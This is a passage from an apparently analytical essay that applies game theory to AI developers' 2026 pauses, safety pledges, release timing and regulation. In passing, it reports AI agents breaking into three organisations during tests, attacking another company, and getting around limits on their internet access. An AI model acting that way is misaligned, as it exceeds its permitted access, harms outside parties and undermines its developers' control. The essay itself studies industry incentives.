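OpenAI has slowed down mainly after its own accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

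A model with private risk predicts pauses like these, but developers have also reacted to one another's accidents. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, both because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He urges every developer to act as if the attack had happened to them. A developer that cared only about its own accidents would have had no reason to react. Choi and colleagues' model fits better, because developers with similar technology learn from each other's failures.

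The best evidence that racing is not a dominant strategy came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on anything its rivals did.

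Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's main scenario, a developer's chance of beating two equal rivals would fall from 33 to about 31 percent if it finished six weeks late. Anthropic may lose less than six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some of the delay.

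Some of the work also serves Anthropic's own interests. Better security makes it harder for rivals to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, so part of the delay may be an ordinary effort to keep a lead.

Anthropic had accepted a longer delay earlier in the year. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. But a developer can keep using an unreleased model in its own research, so delaying a release may reduce sales more than it slows development.

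Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. According to Tech Trenches, the company also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If racing were its dominant strategy, Anthropic would have no reason to accept even the 14 days. If it thought a long wait worthwhile whatever its rivals did, it could adopt the 60 days now. The difference suggests that Anthropic will accept a short wait alone and a much longer one if its rivals are bound too, though it calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

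OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. The proposal concerns AI's eventual capabilities and does not include a delay by OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

Competition with China limits how long American developers are willing to slow down. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, and he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, so a slowdown that fits within that lead is not enough. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer of a deal is serious, and to resume slowly if China refuses. Stopping first requires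 less trust in his plan than in *Racing to Ruin*, because work could resume.

### Do release dates cluster?

Developers release models several times a year, so release dates provide more data than pledges do. The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) predicts that competition will make those dates cluster.

In Qi's model, two developers each choose when to release a system that gets better and safer with time. The first to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets the rest. If they release together, each gets half. A developer that releases at time *t* receives

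e<sup>−*rt*</sup> × *q*(*t*) × its market share,

where *r* is the discount rate and *q* is the system's quality. In Qi's example, *q*(*t*) is 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>, *r* is 0.1 and α is 0.7. A developer with no rival would release at 2.40, when quality has reached 91 percent of its maximum. With a rival, each developer wants to release just before the other, which pushes the date forward until going first is worth no more than going second. That happens at 0.38, when quality is only 32 percent.

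Qi concludes that both developers release at that moment, but this is not a Nash equilibrium. If both release at 0.38, each earns 0.15 from half the market for a poor product. A developer that let its rival release first and waited until 2.40 would earn 0.21, because it would have a smaller share of the market but a much better product. The model therefore implies one early release and one late one rather than a cluster. Qi also finds this pattern when one developer is faster than the other.

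Qi supports the prediction with examples instead of a statistical test. The strongest is November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models. Qi says they did so within six days, although the dates given run from the 12th to the 24th. Another example, the releases of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3, spans a year. A similar cluster to the one in 2025 followed a year later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and by November 19 OpenAI and Google had each released two new models, according to Mowshowitz.

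A proper test would compare such clusters with those expected by chance. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, 48 days before Fable 5.2. Suppose four developers each release a model every 48 days, independently of one another. All four releases would then fall within 12 days in one cycle out of 16, or about once every two years. If each released a model every 96 days, this would happen about once in 34 years. Whether the cluster of November 2025 is surprising therefore depends on which models count as frontier releases, and a researcher would have to decide that before looking at the dates.

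Even a statistically significant cluster might have a common cause, such as the arrival of new chips or the business calendar, so direct evidence of a reaction is more useful. Qi recounts that Altman declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and moved resources to speed up OpenAI's response. But a developer following Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy also goes at full speed when it is behind, so this reaction does not show that OpenAI would refuse to slow down once it caught up.

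Model releases continued after the September pledges. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay. This is weak evidence about whether the pledges will work, because a model released in September must have been trained largely before them.

### Cheap talk, share sales and the law

The pledges might be cheap talk, the game theorists' term for non-binding statements that don't themselves change anyone's payoff. In Qi's model, developers ignore such promises. But if others can see and punish a breach, both developers can promise to wait and keep their word. In the example, they could both wait until 2.40.

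Anthropic's delay only partly meets this standard. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Some delay therefore probably took place, but a rival could not have verified its length.

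The prospectus also gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic slowed down to please investors. The company had chosen the delay before the share sale and told investors about it as a risk, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The listing explains the delay less well than it explains the timing of Amodei's essay, which appeared 11 days after the shares began trading. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines, but this is poor evidence that investors approved, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, according to Tech Trenches.

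Liability could explain the pauses that followed accidents. A developer whose agents have broken into another company's systems may face legal claims, and its defence would be much weaker if it changed nothing and the same thing happened again. Liability would then make harm to others a private risk for the developer. From outside, a developer that pauses to limit its liability looks the same as one that pauses because it fears the accident itself.

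*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors of AI developers. It also describes a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that covers catastrophic risk from self-improving AI. A developer that expects monitors to become compulsory gives up little by inviting evaluators in before then, and it may gain some influence over the rules. Amodei's request for legislation is hard to interpret, because developers would benefit from a rule that made everyone careful in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

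Amodei gives employees a larger role than most race models do. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If he is right, competition for staff makes developers safer. But Anthropic benefits from this account, and Amodei does not name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted it.

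### Why the same conduct fits several models

Developers with different motives can behave the same way. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley imagines a developer that thinks AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds AI quickly itself, and about 60 percent if a rival does. Suppose also that the chance is 90 percent if everyone slows down, and that two racing developers are equally likely to win. The chance of a good outcome is 70 percent if both race, 60 percent if this developer stops alone, and 90 percent if both slow down. The developer will refuse to stop alone but offer to slow down with its rival, as a profit-seeking developer would in a stag hunt.

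An agreement to share the profits of AI, like the windfall clause, would make a developer that races for profit less eager to win, but it would have no effect on one that races because it trusts itself more than its rivals.

Calls for a joint slowdown are weak evidence of a stag hunt for the same reason. Suppose a developer in a stag hunt would make such a call 90 percent of the time, and one in a prisoner's dilemma 70 percent of the time, since it too would gain from a binding rule. Hearing the call then multiplies the odds of a stag hunt by only about 1.3. The September statements by Altman, Hassabis and Musk add less evidence than three independent calls would, because all three were responding to the same essay in the same few days.

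Too much else also changed at once. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, AI began to speed up its own development, governments proposed new rules and Anthropic sold shares to the public. Any of these could have made developers more cautious, and there are too few frontier developers to provide a large comparison group that avoided them all. Continued racing would not show which game developers are playing either, because it is consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

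Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative. UA.News reports that Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by then. If Anthropic extends the delay while its rivals train at full speed, racing is probably not its dominant strategy, unless the extra security makes the delay commercially worthwhile. If it starts training before meeting its security goals because a rival has begun a larger run, its restraint depends on what its rivals do. Distinguishing these cases would require the dates of the training runs and the reasons for them, which embedded evaluators could supply if developers let them publish.
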